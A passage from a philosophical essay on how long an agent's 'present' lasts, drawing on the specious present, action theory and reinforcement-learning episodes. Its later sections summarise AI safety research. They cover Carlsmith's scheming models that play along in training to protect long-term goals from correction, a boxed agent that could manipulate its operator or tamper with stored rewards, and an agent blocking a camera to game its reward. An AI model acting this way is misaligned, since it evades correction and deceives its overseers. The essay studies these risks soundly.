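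White concluded that the brain combines information on many time scales and that no duration is special. To White, most of the eight phenomena seemed to involve timing, memory or fatigue rather than the combining of events. An experiment with scrambled film clips came closer to testing the hypothesis, and the clips did become sharply harder to follow when the scrambled stretches grew from about two seconds to about three. But following a spoken story involves combining words over about 0.7 seconds, sentences over about 8 and paragraphs over about 38. When Lerner and colleagues changed the speed of a story, these spans changed with it, so they seem to depend on the amount of information rather than the number of seconds. *Windows on Time* likewise argues that models with many windows fit the evidence better.

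Kent and Wittmann acknowledge White's criticism but think the findings still point to a similar range. They also warn that the processes by which the brain combines events may have nothing to do with how much a person experiences at once. The warning is a fair reply to anyone who takes White's 38-second paragraphs to show that the experienced present lasts 38 seconds, but it equally weakens the evidence for three seconds from metronomes and Necker cubes. A range from 300 milliseconds to three seconds is also so wide that it is hard to specify what would refute it, as White had said of an earlier version.

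In a more recent model, the length of the present depends on the system. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes a simulation in which traces of past inputs fade at different rates and mix with new inputs. If all the traces fade at one rate, the model selects an instantaneous present. With a spread of rates, it can select a present 155 steps long. These simulation steps can't be converted into seconds of human experience, but the result suggests how two minds could have presents of very different lengths.

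### Strawson's short-lived selves

Galen Strawson comes closest to making the span of experience a unit of selfhood. He rejects James's picture of consciousness as a stream and says that consciousness is "always shooting off, fuzzing, shorting out, spurting and stalling" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*). On his view, a self is a subject of experience that exists only as long as the experience does, so a human being has a great many selves, one after another, like pearls on a string.

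He estimates that the lived present lasts 300 milliseconds, but a self could last longer if an unbroken stretch of experience does. If selves lasted exactly 300 milliseconds each, with no gaps between them, sixteen waking hours would contain 192,000 selves.

An agent who cares only about the present could use this view to explain the limit of its concern by saying that it cares about itself and will soon be gone. But Strawson's claim is about what selves are, and it does not follow that each self should care only about itself. A self that lasts a third of a second could want a comfortable old age for the human being it belongs to, just as one of Hedden's time-slices could.

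### Which acts could pay off in time

An act benefits an agent within the span only if it produces a result and the agent feels that result before the span ends. James reports that the physiologist Sigmund Exner took 0.184 seconds on average to move his foot as fast as he could when he saw a spark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a stimulus takes 0.06 to 0.5 seconds to reach experience. Suppose someone moves a foot away from something painful as quickly as Exner did, and the pain stops at once. The person will feel the relief between 0.24 and 0.68 seconds after the signal to move. Some of this time comes before the choice, because the person must first perceive the signal, but the time the relief takes to reach experience always comes after it.

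If the present lasts a hundred milliseconds, almost no action can benefit the agent before it ends. White puts the earliest reportable visual experience at 130 to 150 milliseconds after the stimulus, so the agent could not see the result of an action in time. In 300 milliseconds, a twitch might bring relief if the sensation travels fast. Benussi's 750 milliseconds would be long enough for a reaction like Exner's even if the sensation were slow. Three seconds is enough to scratch an itch or take a sip from a glass already in one's hand.

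Dainton and Strawson hold that the specious present lasts well under a second. Reaching for a glass of water, O'Keefe's example of the least that even a Cyrenaic must care about, takes longer. If Dainton and Strawson are right, a thirsty Cyrenaic who cared about nothing beyond the specious present would have no reason to reach for the water.

For larger choices, the disagreement between the estimates hardly matters. In Parfit's case of the agony and the button, the agent presses the button whether its present lasts a tenth of a second or twelve seconds, because the agony is gone for minutes.

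### Feeling things together

It is still odd for perception to decide which pains matter. If a dentist's drill hurts for three seconds, both the first second and the third seem to matter, even though people cannot hear two claps together when they come that far apart. White observes that combining information over time serves particular tasks, such as recognising a word or picking out movement. How long those tasks take has no obvious bearing on how bad a pain is.

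The best answer begins with the subject who feels the pain. If you have a toothache and an itchy foot, you feel them together, and this seems to make them the sensations of one subject, whereas nobody feels your toothache together with my itch. If feeling sensations together unites them in one subject at a single moment, perhaps it also does so across time. A pain that I will not feel together with anything I feel now would then belong to a different subject, and an agent who cares only about itself could disregard it. This would also answer Brink's doubt about whether "me-now" names any definite subject of compensation, since the term would name the subject of one span of experience.

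However, the example shows at most that sensations felt together have the same subject, not that sensations felt at separate times have different subjects. Arstila points out that a sound lasting twenty seconds takes several specious presents to hear, and it is natural to say that one listener heard all of it. Denying this requires something like Strawson's claim that a subject lasts no longer than its experience. That claim is metaphysical, and no measurement of the specious present could establish it.

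Overlapping spans raise a further difficulty. If three notes are played half a second apart, a listener whose span lasts 0.7 seconds hears the first together with the second, and the second together with the third, but not the first together with the third. Yet if the same subject hears both pairs, that subject hears all three notes. So being heard together cannot be the same as having one hearer. Whether concern passes along such a chain is a separate question. Strawson can avoid the difficulty because his selves follow one another like pearls on a string, without overlapping, but then two twinges a few milliseconds apart may belong to different selves.

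The span also varies with the agent's condition. James thought his own shrank in extreme fatigue, and that hashish might make everything fade ten times as fast. If a one-second span shrank to a tenth of a second, the relief of taking a hand off a stove would probably fall outside it. Someone who believes that only what we feel together matters can accept this, but would also have to accept that people can make an approaching pain stop mattering by going without sleep. James also thought other creatures' spans might differ enormously from ours. If a creature's span were a thousand times as long as a three-second human span, the next fifty minutes would count.

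One person may even have several spans at the same time. Someone with a toothache who is listening to a story combines the words of a paragraph over about 38 seconds, but hardly anyone would say that he feels 38 seconds of toothache as a whole. If both spans count, *d* is 38 seconds for the pleasure of the story and perhaps less than one second for the pain, but the formula for present-only concern can use only one value at a time. Kent and Wittmann could reply that following a story depends on memory and that only the shorter span is a span of experience. In that case, much of what the listener enjoys in the story, such as a joke that takes half a minute to tell, does not fit into his present.

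## The time taken by one deliberation or one action

Perhaps the present should be measured by what the agent does instead of what it perceives, so that it lasts as long as one deliberation or one action. Telling a half-minute joke, for example, is one action, though it takes too long to fit in one span of experience. Aelian reports that Aristippus recommended something similar, telling people to attend to the part of the day in which they were acting or thinking.

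This proposal is attractive because it bases the boundary of the present on agency, and present-only concern is meant to guide an agent's choices. It also seems to fit O'Keefe's glass of water, because reaching, lifting and drinking are parts of one action however many seconds they take. The length of the present would vary from case to case, but there would be a reason for it each time.

### Making up one's mind

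Podgorski (2016) argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that even if Hedden is right to judge an agent's attitudes moment by moment, rationality involves more than those attitudes. Podgorski compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno argued that a flying arrow never moves, because at each instant it occupies a space of its own size and so isn't moving at that instant. This doesn't follow, because motion takes place over intervals. Likewise, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at a single instant, but people can disobey it over an interval. Podgorski thinks some requirements of rationality are like that order and apply to processes such as reasoning.

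Podgorski's main example assumes only that responding to evidence takes some time, however little. My friend Minnie, a pathological liar, promises to come to my birthday party. Normally I should expect her to stay away. But Minnie believes that breaking a promise made on the thirteenth of the month would curse her, and today is the thirteenth. I take this in at *t*₀, and the earliest I can finish forming a belief is *t*₁. Exactly at *t*₁, I will forget the date, so the evidence I have then suggests that she won't come. Podgorski argues that it is still rational to form the belief that she will, since I would have had to ignore good evidence while reasoning to form the opposite belief. I may have to give the belief up afterwards, but at *t*₁ I have had no chance to respond to losing the evidence.

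Podgorski also asks what makes a stretch of reasoning a single process. Suppose lightning strikes a woman halfway through an inference, so that she forgets her evidence and stops. Elsewhere, lightning happens to put another woman's brain into the state of someone halfway through the same inference, and she completes it. If we join the first woman's half to the second woman's, the result matches a successful inference moment by moment. Yet neither woman has formed a belief in response to evidence, because there is no causal link between the evidence and the belief.

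In *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility* (2015), Hedden describes reasoning as a self-help tool for agents with limited minds, so a theory of ideal rationality need not include rules for it. Replying to Podgorski, Hedden finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on reasoning. These would be derivative, because a way of reasoning would be rational only to the extent that it tended to help the agent meet the requirements that apply at individual moments. Hlobil sides with Podgorski in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2015).

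Whoever is right, the dispute is about how to assess a stretch of reasoning, and a rule for that doesn't determine what the reasoner should care about. But Hedden's description reveals a drawback in using deliberation as a boundary. If reasoning is a tool for limited minds, better minds need less of it and would have shorter presents. Someone who compares two options in a second would have a present one-sixtieth as long as that of someone who takes a minute. Michael Bratman's "frictionless deliberators", which Ferrero (2022) mentions in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, would have hardly any present, because these idealised agents complete complex deliberations in a single moment.

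A worse problem is that deliberation ends with the choice. If the present lasted only as long as the deliberation, its length *d*, measured from the moment of choice, would be zero, and all options would tie. A woman deciding between tea and coffee would have no reason to prefer either, because she will drink only after she has decided.

The deliberation would still count while it lasted, and she can prolong it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* observes that there is no intrinsic limit on how long a person could spend deliberating. Suppose she is deliberating in a warm bath that gives her one unit of pleasure a minute. If she decides immediately, nothing further counts, but if she goes on thinking for an hour, she adds sixty units to her present. She therefore has a reason to put off the decision for as long as the bath stays warm. If she is standing barefoot on a cold floor,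 she has a reason to name either drink at once, because the cold will stop counting when she has decided, even though her feet will be just as cold.

In the formula for present-only concern, *d* was the same for every option. Here *d* varies with the option, so by choosing when to stop thinking, the agent also chooses which experiences matter. (A similar difficulty arises if she can influence when an episode ends.) A defender could say that her present ends when she has thought for long enough, whether or not she stops. But how much thought is enough depends on what is at stake in the decision, and she has no stake in anything that happens after it.

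### How far an action stretches

If the present also includes the action that follows the decision, it may include some of the results. How many it includes depends on where the action ends.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg noticed that we can describe an action to include more or fewer of its consequences. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) recounts his example. Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him. Feinberg called this the accordion effect because we can stretch or squeeze the description like an accordion.

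Feinberg's version of the accordion effect requires a specific verb for causing the result. English has "kill" for causing a death but no such verb for causing an accident. If the present stretched as far as the verbs allowed, Paul's death would fall inside the present of Peter, who killed him, but an accident would fall outside the present of a driver who caused it by running a stop light, merely because English lacks the verb. The philosopher Donald Davidson dropped the requirement and held that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. If the present stretched that far, it would last until the action's final effect, which might come centuries later.

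Fockner explains that Feinberg was interested in responsibility and wanted to show that many sentences about what a person did contain a hidden claim about what the person caused. The extent of someone's responsibility need not show how long the action lasted. Fockner also agrees with Davidson that including more of an action's effects in its description changes only the description. For Davidson, flipping a switch, turning on the light and alerting a burglar can all be one action, and we "never do more than move our bodies".

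Judith Jarvis Thomson's "The Time of a Killing" asks how long an action lasts. Bennett's *Shooting, Killing, and Dying* (1973) illustrates the problem with a duel. A shoots B at dawn, and B dies of the wound at dusk. If A killed B at dawn, A killed someone who was still alive at noon. If the killing went on until dusk, A was still killing B all afternoon, even if A died just after firing. Thomson thought no short answer was fully satisfactory, but on her view the killing extends from the shot to the death.

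Bennett answers that A performed one action, at dawn, which was a shooting when it happened and became a killing at dusk. Events can acquire characteristics after they are over. Richard Wagner's birth in 1813, for example, became the birth of the composer of *Parsifal* when he composed the opera about 1880. So the killing ended when the shooting ended. Bennett makes an exception for very short delays: if B dies almost at once, A is killing B while shooting. Without this exception, Bennett says, the present would have no length and could contain no events. *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* (2020), a more recent paper, rejects the search for an event that corresponds to the killing and explains the case in terms of processes.

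Suppose that A's present lasts as long as his action, and that he has been hit in the arm. Binding the arm now would hurt, but it would keep the arm from throbbing at noon. On Thomson's view, the throbbing counts, because A will still be killing B at noon. On Bennett's view, A's present lasts about a second, so the throbbing doesn't count. It is hard to believe that how long B takes to die affects whether A should bind his own arm.

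If A cares now about performing an act that will become a killing, he cares about the future, because B's death at dusk is what makes the act a killing. Present-only concern depends on when outcomes happen. Bennett's account may also tempt A to call his concern present-only, on the grounds that he cares only about performing the act now and not about B's death.

### Looking for the smallest action

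If actions can last so long, perhaps the present should last only as long as the smallest one. Philosophers call an action basic if the agent does not do it by doing something else. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man poisons the people in a house by pumping water, and he pumps the water by moving his arms. But he doesn't seem to move his arms by doing anything else. The usual argument that basic actions must exist is that nobody could ever begin to act if they always had to do something else first.

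Ferrero uses this unit to define "pure momentary agents", who exist, act and care only within a single moment. He defines a moment as the shortest interval in which such an agent can perform a basic action, so it is longer than an instant and its length depends on the agent's abilities. Ferrero also describes agents who live longer but still care only about the present moment. For example, a pigeon pecking seeds is concerned only with the seeds in front of it, although the food will sustain it long after it stops pecking.

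Philosophers disagree about which actions are basic. Many choose simple movements such as raising an eyebrow, some include tying one's shoes, and others think that only trying to move is basic. Whether an action is basic can also depend on what it means to do it "by doing something else." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a baseball pitcher may not know how to make the right arm movement except by pitching, so the pitch may be basic in terms of know-how. But the movement is his means of pitching, so in that sense the pitch is not basic.

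A basic activity need not be short, either. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, defines it as something the agent can be doing without needing further knowledge of how to do it. Someone who can walk and knows where the park is can walk there "just like that", even if it takes twenty minutes. Jones, in Hornsby's example, is so practised at buttering toast that he simply butters it, whereas a beginner might have to attend to each stroke of the knife. If basic activities set the length of the present, the beginner's present would last for one stroke, while Jones's would last until he had buttered the whole slice.

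Michael Thompson, another philosopher of action, argues that every action of moving something somewhere contains a smaller one. Suppose I intentionally push a stone to the end of a path. As I set off, I am also pushing it to the halfway point, and Thompson sees no reason to deny that I do both intentionally. The first half of the path has its own halfway point, and so on without end. If the whole push takes sixteen seconds at a steady speed, the first half takes eight, and after ten halvings the action lasts a sixty-fourth of a second. I start all of these actions at once, so if my present lasts for "one action", *d* could be anywhere from sixteen seconds to almost nothing.

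Hornsby replies that a person can push a stone through a place without intentionally pushing it *to* that place. The person may have no idea where a randomly chosen point on the path is, and would have had to find out if told to push the stone there. Hornsby compares this to a film of Jones buttering toast. The projectionist can stop the film anywhere, but Jones was not doing a different thing at every possible stopping point. Only the stretch from when he started to when he finished or stopped has boundaries of its own. The review of *Time and the Philosophy of Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports a similar reply by Kim Frost, who treats the segments of a movement as aspects of an action and denies that they are all intentional actions. But Lavin, in *Must There Be Basic Action?*, finds no good reason to believe in basic actions.

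Hornsby seems to be right about the stone, since dividing a movement into parts doesn't make each part something I set out to do. But real actions often lack clear boundaries. Before making an omelette, a person decides to make one, checks the ingredients and goes out for milk. Thompson and several others regard the divisions between intending, preparing and doing as largely arbitrary with respect to the activity itself, though some philosophers disagree. Actions can also overlap, as when a person cooks a snack while in the middle of writing a letter.

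Other actions never reach their intended end. Hornsby's runner Ann sets out to run a mile but stops when she twists her ankle. Suppose the mile would have taken ten minutes and she stops after four. A pleasure due seven minutes after she sets off lies within her present if her present extends to when she meant to finish, but not if it extends only to when she actually stops. In the second case, she has no way of knowing, as she sets off, that the pleasure lies outside her present.

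### Making a cup of tea

The woman who was choosing between tea and coffee has a slight headache and decides on tea. One second later, she has pressed the switch on the kettle. After three minutes, the water has boiled and she has poured it onto the leaves. The tea is ready after seven minutes, she takes her first sip after eight, and the cup is empty after twenty. An hour after her decision, the caffeine has cured her headache. The table applies each account to her case, including what Bennett and Thomson say about killings.

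| What sets the boundary | Length of the present (*d*) | Does the first sip count? | Does the end of the headache count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberating | Zero | No | No |
| Part of pressing the switch (Michael Thompson) | Under one second, with no shortest length | No | No |
| Pressing the switch, as a basic movement | One second | No | No |
| Making tea, until her last movement (Bennett) | Three minutes | No | No |
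| Making tea, until the tea is ready (Thomson) | Seven minutes | No | No |
| Having a cup of tea, as a basic activity (Hornsby) | Twenty minutes | Yes | No |
| Curing her headache (accordion effect) | One hour | Yes | Yes |

The agent has a reason to make tea for the pleasure of drinking it if her action is having a cup of tea, but not if it is only making the tea, because the pleasure begins a minute after the tea is ready. The Annicereans held that each action has its own end, the pleasure resulting from it, so they would have to say which of these is the action.

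The agent's intention rules out some descriptions of her action, but it doesn't settle how long the action takes. Anscombe pointed out that an action is intentional only under some descriptions, and she gave the example of a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He may scare a squirrel without meaning to, but he still means to do several things. He moves his arms to pump water, pumps water to poison the people in the house, and poisons them because he hopes to bring about world peace. These could take anywhere from a second, for one stroke of the pump, to decades, for world peace.

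The appeal to intention is also circular for an agent who cares only about the present. The agent's intention would have to determine how far its concern reaches, but what it intends depends on what it cares about. If the woman's present lasts twenty minutes, the pleasure of the tea falls within it, so she has a reason to intend to have a cup, which takes twenty minutes. If her present lasts an hour, the end of the headache falls within it, so she has a reason to intend to cure it, which takes an hour. Either length would justify the intention that produces it, and the proposal gives no reason to prefer one.

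Even if she settles on having a cup of tea, the end of her twenty-minute present is fixed, so after nineteen minutes she has only one minute left. If a bath she left running will overflow in five minutes at that point, the flood falls outside her present, and she has no reason to get up and turn off the tap. The flood will count if she first starts something that lasts long enough, such as a crossword.

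While having tea, she may also be baking bread that needs another forty minutes in the oven. The two actions set different values of *d*, but it would be strange if a pain due in half an hour mattered to her as a baker but not as a tea drinker.

### Korsgaard on the merely present self

All these versions assume that an agent could care only about its present if we could say how long the present lasts. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard questions whether agents have a merely present self. She is replying to Parfit, who argued that no deep metaphysical fact makes someone the same person over time. She supposes that he is right and looks for a practical basis for the unity of a person.

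Korsgaard begins with a single moment. A person has many conflicting desires but only one body to act with. If the two halves of a brain sent contradictory orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done, so they have to agree. When people deliberate, they also choose between their desires as though they were something over and above those desires, with reasons for acting on one or another. She concludes that people are unified because they must act, whatever the metaphysical facts are.

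Korsgaard then extends the argument over time. To choose at all, the present self must identify with something that gives it reasons, and this may be a friendship or a career, which makes sense only over a long period. And any action, "no matter how trivial, takes you some way into the future". She concludes that the idea of "a merely present self" has no clear content when we think of a person as an agent.

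The argument works well against a present without length. An agent confined to an instant could not carry out any choice, just as the man at the stove could not move his hand. The argument also shows that acting sets no fixed upper limit on the present, since agents do things that take a second, such as pressing a switch, and things that may take fifty years, such as keeping up a friendship. So being an agent doesn't by itself explain why the tea drinker stops caring after twenty minutes.

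But it does not follow that an agent's concern must cover its whole life, since "some way into the future" may mean one second. To argue for a longer span, Korsgaard relies on the things people actually choose, such as careers and family life. Even then, she claims only that people need to identify with their future *to the extent that* they see themselves as carrying out something like a plan of life. This does not apply to someone who never acts on such a plan, and Korsgaard says only that what people identify with will "very likely" carry them into the future.

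Ferrero's pure momentary agents each last as long as one basic action, so they also seem to make the idea of a merely present self clear. Korsgaard could reply that such an agent isn't merely present, because even a basic action extends beyond the moment the agent chooses it. That is true if the present is an instant, but if the present lasts as long as a basic action, the agent can act without caring about anything beyond the present.

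In a note, Korsgaard suggests that even the idea of a momentary experience is suspect, because pain is worse when one has been in pain for a long while. This may show that how bad a pain is now depends on what came before, but it gives an agent no reason to care about later pains.

Being in the middle of a long action does not make an agent care about the rest of it either. Ferrero points out that it is always up to the agent at the time whether to keep endorsing a plan it made earlier. Saying "that planner was me" doesn't settle the matter. If this means only that the agent's life has been continuous, the agent could still have changed its mind completely. If it means that the agent and the planner are parts of one integrated agent, it is true only if the agent still endorses the plan. Someone who has pushed a stone halfway along a path may stop caring where it was going and walk away. The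 action then ends halfway and, if actions set the length of the present, that present ends with it.

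## Episodes set from outside

If an agent's actions set the length of its present, the agent can end that present by losing interest and walking away. A boundary that somebody else sets would not depend on the agent's interest. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training artificial agents, routinely use such boundaries and call the stretch between two of them an episode.

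In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step and receives a number, called a reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent so that it tends to collect more reward. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an episode ends when the system enters a terminal state, from which no more reward comes, and the next episode starts from a new initial state. In chess, checkmate ends the episode and the pieces go back to their starting squares. If *r*(*k*) is the reward at step *k* and the episode ends at step *T*, the total that counts at step *k* is

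*G*(*k*) = *r*(*k*) + *r*(*k* + 1) + … + *r*(*T* − 1),

and from step *T* onwards it is zero. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 1, every reward before the end counts in full and every reward after it counts for nothing. This is the formula for present-only concern with a fixed boundary, where *d* is the time left in the episode.

Nobody needs a theory of the self to apply this. A rule such as "stop after 1,000 steps" leaves no borderline cases, and it works whether or not the agent has experiences that last three seconds, or any experiences at all. (An agent's "concern" here is just whatever its choices serve.)

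*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how closely an agent can follow such a boundary. The agent starts in a safe place, where it can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. The jump lands it in a trap with no exit, where every further step gives a reward of −1. Jumping with *n* steps left afterwards brings 1 − *n* in total, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. The trap would be a disaster if the episode went on, much like the fifty years of agony in Parfit's case. Pardo and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated hopping robot, which learned to throw itself forward and fall just as its time ran out.

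But the agent can do this only if it can tell how much time remains. Otherwise, its best policy in the trap problem is never to jump, no matter how exactly the trainer has fixed the end.

Trainers also use time limits for convenience, to give an agent more varied experience. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cut-off. After training this way on runs of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. So whether a time limit during training limits what the agent aims at depends on how the training method treats it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes runs cut short by a maximum length as segments of episodes, because they never reach a terminal state.

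### Two meanings of "episode"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or an interaction with a chatbot user, after which trainers give a reward. The *incentivized episode* is the span over which training directly pressures the model to optimise. If the model neglects results within that span, it gets less reward and training changes it. Results after that span don't affect those changes. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, for example, the incentivized episode could last at most six months and could be much shorter.

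Carlsmith uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show how the period that trainers call an episode can differ from the incentivized episode. Each day, which the trainers call an episode, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself (defect) or give 10 units to the next day's agent (cooperate). Defecting always earns 1 more unit that day (11 instead of 10 if the previous day's agent cooperated, 1 instead of 0 if it defected). Over a hundred days, however, an agent that always cooperates collects 990 units, while one that always defects collects 100. If the incentivized episode is one day, training should produce an agent that defects. If training pressures the agent to cooperate, the incentivized episode is longer than the trainers' one-day episode.

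Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran an experiment of this kind with very simple agents. An agent that defected gained half a point immediately and lost a full point at the next step. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward should have mattered. With a standard policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they bring more reward, the agents almost always learned to defect. But when the researchers trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, large populations often learned to cooperate.

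Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, also led to cooperation 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. An agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −½. Its estimate for cooperation can therefore be about as high as its estimate for defection, even though switching to defection would always raise the immediate reward. The agent has only these estimates and no model of what comes next, so its cooperation is poor evidence that it cares about the next step. The cooperation still makes the incentivized episode hard to identify, and Carlsmith concedes that the concept is difficult to measure or define precisely.

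Krueger and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another agent. Cooperation fell almost to the level of the standard method, though with small populations it sometimes stayed as high as 20 per cent. The remedy did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation.

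### How goals can outrun an episode

Even if trainers identify the incentivized episode correctly, the model may end up with goals that reach beyond it. Carlsmith describes two routes.

On the first, a long-term goal develops because it happens to do well in training. Suppose trainers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The goal "get gold coins" can earn the model as much reward as "get gold coins within ten minutes", and Carlsmith suggests that goals don't come with time limits by default. Similarly, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still want it solved after the five minutes are up. Training discourages long-term goals when they get in the way of short-term reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it scores badly. Trainers can also offer the model a choice between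 coins now and more coins later, and correct it for waiting. But once a model understands that it is in training, it might take the coins now to protect its long-term goal from correction.

On the second route, the long-term goal develops *because* it makes the model try harder to score well. A model that wants only to satisfy its curiosity during the episode may neglect its task. If its curiosity extended far into the future, it would have a reason to perform well now, so that it could get through training unchanged and satisfy its curiosity later. Training could therefore favour the longer goal. But training works by tiny adjustments that must each improve the score, and making the goal slightly longer may not improve it. Carlsmith compares this to making tiny changes to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in order to turn him into someone devoted to the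 distant future. He doubts that this would work but does not rule out the second route for AI systems. Neither route rests on experimental evidence. The first seems more likely because it requires only that training fail to remove a goal that doesn't lower the score.

The unit of measurement is also a problem, because Carlsmith defines the episode in calendar time, but a model may learn to think in steps, words or clicks. Suppose it learns that it has 100 clicks. At one click a second, its present lasts less than two minutes. If it has to wait an hour for a person's answer after each click, its present lasts more than four days.

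An agent's concern can also be short without a time limit. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares whether its answer is honest but doesn't care what the answer leads to.

### A room whose door ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose episode ends with a physical event. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An episode has a fixed number of steps, but if the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and the agent gets 0 for each remaining step. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, keeps the door rule.

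This setup is meant to give the agent no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent might persuade the operator to seize a bank or release a computer virus, but the operator could do so only after leaving, and by then the agent has received every reward for the episode. Because the agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode, it gains nothing from such a plan.

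The door guarantees only that events outside cannot affect the agent's rewards before the episode ends. It does not make the agent indifferent to later rewards. Cohen and colleagues write that indifference into the agent's objective separately. An agent in the same room, with the same exact episode boundary, would have a reason to influence what the operator did overnight if it also cared about tomorrow's episode.

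The rewards may also not be settled when the door opens. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might take its reward to be whatever number the computer has stored. The operator could later be tricked into starting a process that alters the stored number, which would change the episode's reward after the episode had ended. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this hypothesis as well as the intended one.

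They make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. Given that assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent becoming unambitious in the long run approaches one as the penalty on memory grows. The algorithm would need far too much computation to run, and the proof doesn't cover the agent's early behaviour, so the design is mainly useful as an account of what an outside boundary would require.

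### When the agent can move the end

Many episodes end with an event that the agent can bring about or delay. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the length of a conversation with a chatbot depends partly on the chatbot's decisions. Such an agent can lengthen its present, just as the woman in the warm bath could by putting off her decision.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose option *a* brings a total reward *R*ₐ and ends the episode after *T*ₐ steps. If the designer adds a constant *c* to the reward for every step, the value of the option becomes

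*V*(*a*) = *R*ₐ + *cT*ₐ.

The added term can change an agent's choice only when episodes differ in length, because otherwise it is the same for every option. An agent that can earn 5 points in two steps or 6 points in ten will choose the 6 points if *c* is zero. If *c* is −1, the totals are 3 and −4, so it chooses the 5 points. A bonus for each step favors longer episodes. Pardo and colleagues saw one simulated robot stay in place and collect its bonus for remaining upright instead of moving forward. The boxed agent's rewards are never negative, so it never gains by ending an episode early, and it usually has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the last step.

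In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that can stop its episode from ending. In their Camera Dropbox environment, the agent pushes boxes around a grid, usually four squares by four. It gains 1 point for each box that falls into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step, and the episode lasts at most fifty steps. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then get both boxes in. If getting one box in takes ten steps, the agent scores 0.9. If blocking the camera and getting both in takes thirty, it scores 1.7.

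One could deny that the agent has lengthened its present. A terminal state, by definition, leads only to itself and brings no reward, so an episode that ends at step ten is mathematically equivalent to one that runs to step fifty with zeros for the last forty steps. On this view, the present always lasts fifty steps, and ending early is one of the things that can happen in it. That seems right for a grid world, where nothing happens after the end. But a person's life goes on after they close a conversation with a chatbot, so the zeros would stand for real events that the designer has chosen not to count.

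### From one token to stored memory

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and several units could serve as their episodes.

The shortest episode one could consider is a single token. Carlsmith warns against treating it as the incentivized episode, even for a model trained only to predict the next token. In the usual design, the computation a model does at one token can also help it predict later ones, and training encourages it to use its resources to improve those later predictions too.

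The next unit is one reply. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), an episode in the older kind of training on human preferences starts with a prompt and ends after one response. Training for agents, which use tools and act over many turns, has longer episodes, though rewards may still arrive after each reply. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places them at the marker that closes each turn, because the environment carries out a command such as "go south" only when the command is complete. But the timing of a reward does not determine how much behaviour it evaluates. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the only reward falls on the last token of the run and depends on everything the agent did from the beginning.

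Carlsmith gives a whole conversation as one example of an intuitive episode. *SAPO* (2026) instead ties each episode to one task and rewards the outcome when the episode is complete. Neither unit always contains the other, since a user can request two tasks in one conversation or work on one task over several conversations.

Stored memory makes the end of an episode harder to find. *Agent-R1* (2025) lets the text a model receives at each turn preserve or transform the earlier history. *BiPACE* (2026) builds a new prompt at every step from the current observation and a history that may be summarized, which makes runs of more than fifty steps possible. In both cases the run still ends, but if an agent saves notes in a file and reads them the following week, its work has no terminal state unless somebody adds one.

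Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program. Reading the documentation carefully in the first reply takes the agent extra effort, but it will lead to a better repair in the fifth reply, and to a better second repair if the user asks for one later in the conversation. If the agent saves a note, the reading will also help with a different program next week.

| Unit | What marks its end | Does the first repair count? | Does the second repair count? | Does next week's work count? |
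|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The next token | No | No | No |
| One reply | The marker that closes the turn | No | No | No |
| One task | Delivery of the first repair | Yes | No | No |
| One conversation | The user's last message | Yes | Yes | No |
| Work with stored memory | Deletion of the notes, if it ever happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first four units end at exact points, but the agent is inside all of them at once, so we cannot choose one by exactness alone. The agent's training record alone is not enough either. After training, a model may carry out task after task without receiving rewards. Any concern it then has comes from its training, but as Carlsmith's two routes suggest, that concern may not end where its training episodes did.

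### Choosing how far ahead to optimise

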